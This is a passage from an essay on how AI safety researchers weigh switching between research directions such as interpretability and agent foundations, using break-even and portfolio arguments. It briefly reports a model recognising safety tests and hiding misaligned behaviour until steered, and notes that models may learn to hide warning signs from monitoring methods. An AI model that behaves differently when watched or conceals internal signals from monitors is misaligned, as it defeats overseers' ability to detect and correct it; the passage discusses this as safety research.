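Tan doubted that the field was feasible, but fit seems to have been the deciding factor. He thought his biggest problem was motivation, since he disliked working on the basic methods and cared more about high-level questions. He also lacked mentors and collaborators, and thought he managed his time poorly. Six unproductive months under those conditions are good evidence about his fit, but weak evidence about whether the field is feasible. He admitted that he hadn't learned much about the technical questions from his findings.

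Tan felt conflicted about leaving interpretability just as other people were becoming more optimistic about it. He agreed with a commenter that short timelines were the crux. The commenter thought mechanistic interpretability would clearly be the best approach if there were plenty of time. Someone with Tan's doubts but longer timelines would have had a better reason to stay and look for a mentor.

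His account also shows how hard it is to guess r. He wasn't sure that mechanistic interpretability had taught him much about training or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large experiments. He thought he had mostly learned habits, such as being careful not to fool himself. But he was about to join a research programme under Owain Evans, whose work he admired, so he had already found the mentor he had lacked before.

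### A whole team changes direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks to work on problems that seem to matter directly for making AGI safe. It now measures its progress with research tasks that people can attempt on today's models, such as uncovering a goal deliberately trained into a model.

Neel Nanda's team spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's internal activity more accurately. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough or what it would allow people to do. The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but much simpler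 methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

A case from Anthropic made the new approach look better. In safety tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being tested and one about ordinary use, and subtracted the difference as the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The method took no deep understanding of the model, and it wasn't possible until models became capable enough to notice tests.

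The Google DeepMind team made this move mainly because of feasibility. Full reverse-engineering had progressed more slowly than the team hoped, while better models had made other problems easier to study. The team also cites short timelines, because it puts a substantial probability on AGI within two to five years. But it says it would also want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because it expects long-term progress to consist of shorter steps.

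The move was also easy because the team already knew how to work with the insides of models and investigate odd behaviour carefully, and it chose new problems where those skills gave it an advantage. In terms of the rule, r was close to zero and m may have been above 1. An agent foundations researcher who starts training debaters can't expect values this favourable.

### Staying, and moving towards theory

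*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same history. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a mechanism of more than two dozen attention heads, each containing 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. Still, this is measurable progress in ambitious interpretability, which others left because progress was too slow.

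Gao keeps working towards a full understanding of neural networks mainly because he thinks it is important. He compares this understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from what it prints. He thinks it would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. He also expects deep knowledge to remain useful when AI systems change. He admits that fully understanding a network might be impossible, so his choice makes sense only if the benefit is large enough to make up for a low chance of success.

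Richard Ngo's case comes closest to a move towards theory. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, he writes that he didn't use to care whether people could know in advance that an alignment method would work, but has changed his mind. He now wants more research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks asking how research will be useful within ten years discourages such work, since Newton couldn't have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it.

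Side effects strongly influenced Ngo's choice. He regards agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as roughly the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good, and is unsure whether RLHF, model evaluations and most governance work do good or harm. Rohin Shah replied that almost any action could turn out harmful, but that in aggregate this work greatly reduces expected risk. When Ngo applies the break-even rule, he values the other directions near zero, so even a modest chance that theory succeeds justifies moving, but anyone who shares Shah's estimate needs a much better reason to move.

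These accounts record what people believed when they made their choices, and people tend to describe their own choices as reasonable. Their later output would be better evidence that they chose well, but it still wouldn't show what they would have done if they had stayed.

### Why most people shouldn't join a direction that needs more people

A single researcher gains little from splitting their time between two directions, because they would have to train for both. A field can divide its people among many directions, and usually should if each person added to a direction contributes less than the one before. The best division can assign very few people to a direction rather than none.

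Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that N people in a direction produce w × ln N, where w is larger when each doubling of people is worth more. One more person adds about w/N. The field does best when w/N is the same in every direction, since otherwise it would gain by moving someone from a direction where w/N is lower to one where it is higher. N is then proportional to w, so a direction with 2% of the total w should have 2% of the people.

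About 620 people work in technical AI safety, and about eight of them work in agent foundations. If 2% of them should work in agent foundations, it should have about 12 people. It would then need four more, even though the other 98% of researchers are right not to join.

It doesn't follow that four people should move from other directions. At the present numbers, one more person in agent foundations is worth

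(0.02 / 8) / (0.98 / 612) ≈ 1.56

times as much as one more elsewhere. That is almost exactly what someone with five years left, a year of retraining and 80% productivity would need to break even. They would gain nothing by moving. A newcomer who has to train for either direction would gain the full 56%, if equally suited to both. When moving is expensive, a field can correct its balance more cheaply through newcomers than by persuading established researchers to switch.

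A second argument for a portfolio doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Suppose scalable oversight has a 60% chance of being enough to make AI safe, and some theory of agents has a 10% chance. If the theory would succeed only when oversight also succeeds, it adds nothing to the overall chance of success. If the two are independent, it adds 4 percentage points. If it would succeed only when oversight fails, it adds all 10. Two directions with the same chance of success can therefore be worth very different amounts to the field, depending on how likely each is to succeed when other directions fail.

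*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes this kind of argument about the plan to use weaker AI systems to align smarter ones. It predicts that the plan will work in many scenarios but says it "really shouldn't be our only plan." It also warns of an ambiguous result, where nobody can tell whether the problem is solved.

Interpretability researchers have made the same argument for keeping the ambitious version of their field. One pointed out that practical methods generally find a warning sign inside a model and act on it, which can lead models to hide the sign. Such methods may therefore stop working at some point, while full understanding might continue to work. This researcher liked the practical work but didn't want the field to abandon the ambitious kind entirely, and thought a direction should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years and perhaps a lot of help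 from AI. Another thought humans could not fully understand a network, but still wanted the field to include most of the ambitious projects because many might produce new tools.

A small theory programme is also cheap to keep, because it needs little programming or computing power. At $200,000 a person, eight theorists cost $1.6 million a year. However, one commenter who thought agent foundations was a healthy part of a portfolio compared it to mathematicians playing with ideas that eventually lead to calculus. Calculus turned out to be essential for building rockets, but it took a very long time.

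### When everyone leaves at once

Google DeepMind says that one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good with practical work, and that reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several. But if everyone follows this advice at once, the field will shift much further toward practical work than Google DeepMind intended.

Suppose 20 people work in a direction that would ideally have 12, and each is considering a move to a much larger field. When N people work in the direction, one more person is worth N/12 times as much in the larger field as in the direction. Everyone has five years left, and anyone who moves would spend one year retraining and then be 80% as productive. Moving therefore yields the equivalent of 3.2 years of work instead of five, so leaving is better if N/12 is above 1.56.

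At N = 20 the ratio is 1.67, so one person should leave. At 19 it is 1.58, so a second should leave. At 18 it is 1.5, and everyone who remains should stay. But if all 20 do the calculation on the same day, each correctly gets a ratio of 1.67 and leaves, so the direction loses 20 people instead of two.

People can avoid this by finding out what others plan to do and deciding one at a time. Differences in fit help too, because those with the most to gain from moving tend to leave first, and those best suited to the direction have reason to stay. Funders can also commit to supporting a minimum number of people, so that the last few don't have to leave just because everyone else did.

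These judgments require a rough count of the people working on a direction, which isn't always available. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on practical interpretability. Google DeepMind's team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, although its advice about what the next researcher should do depends on that. Errors matter more in small directions because each departure removes a larger share of the researchers. If one of the eight people in agent foundations leaves, the direction loses an eighth of its researchers, compared with about 2% for a group of 45.

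A direction that everyone has left is also harder to restart than one where a few researchers remain. Newcomers learn from experienced researchers which ideas have already failed and what progress looks like, and much of that never appears in papers. Ngo worries that the next generation of safety researchers could give up on understanding intelligence at a fundamental level before they know what they are giving up. If timelines turned out to be long, or governments paused AI development, newcomers to an abandoned direction might spend the first years of the extra time relearning what its former researchers knew.
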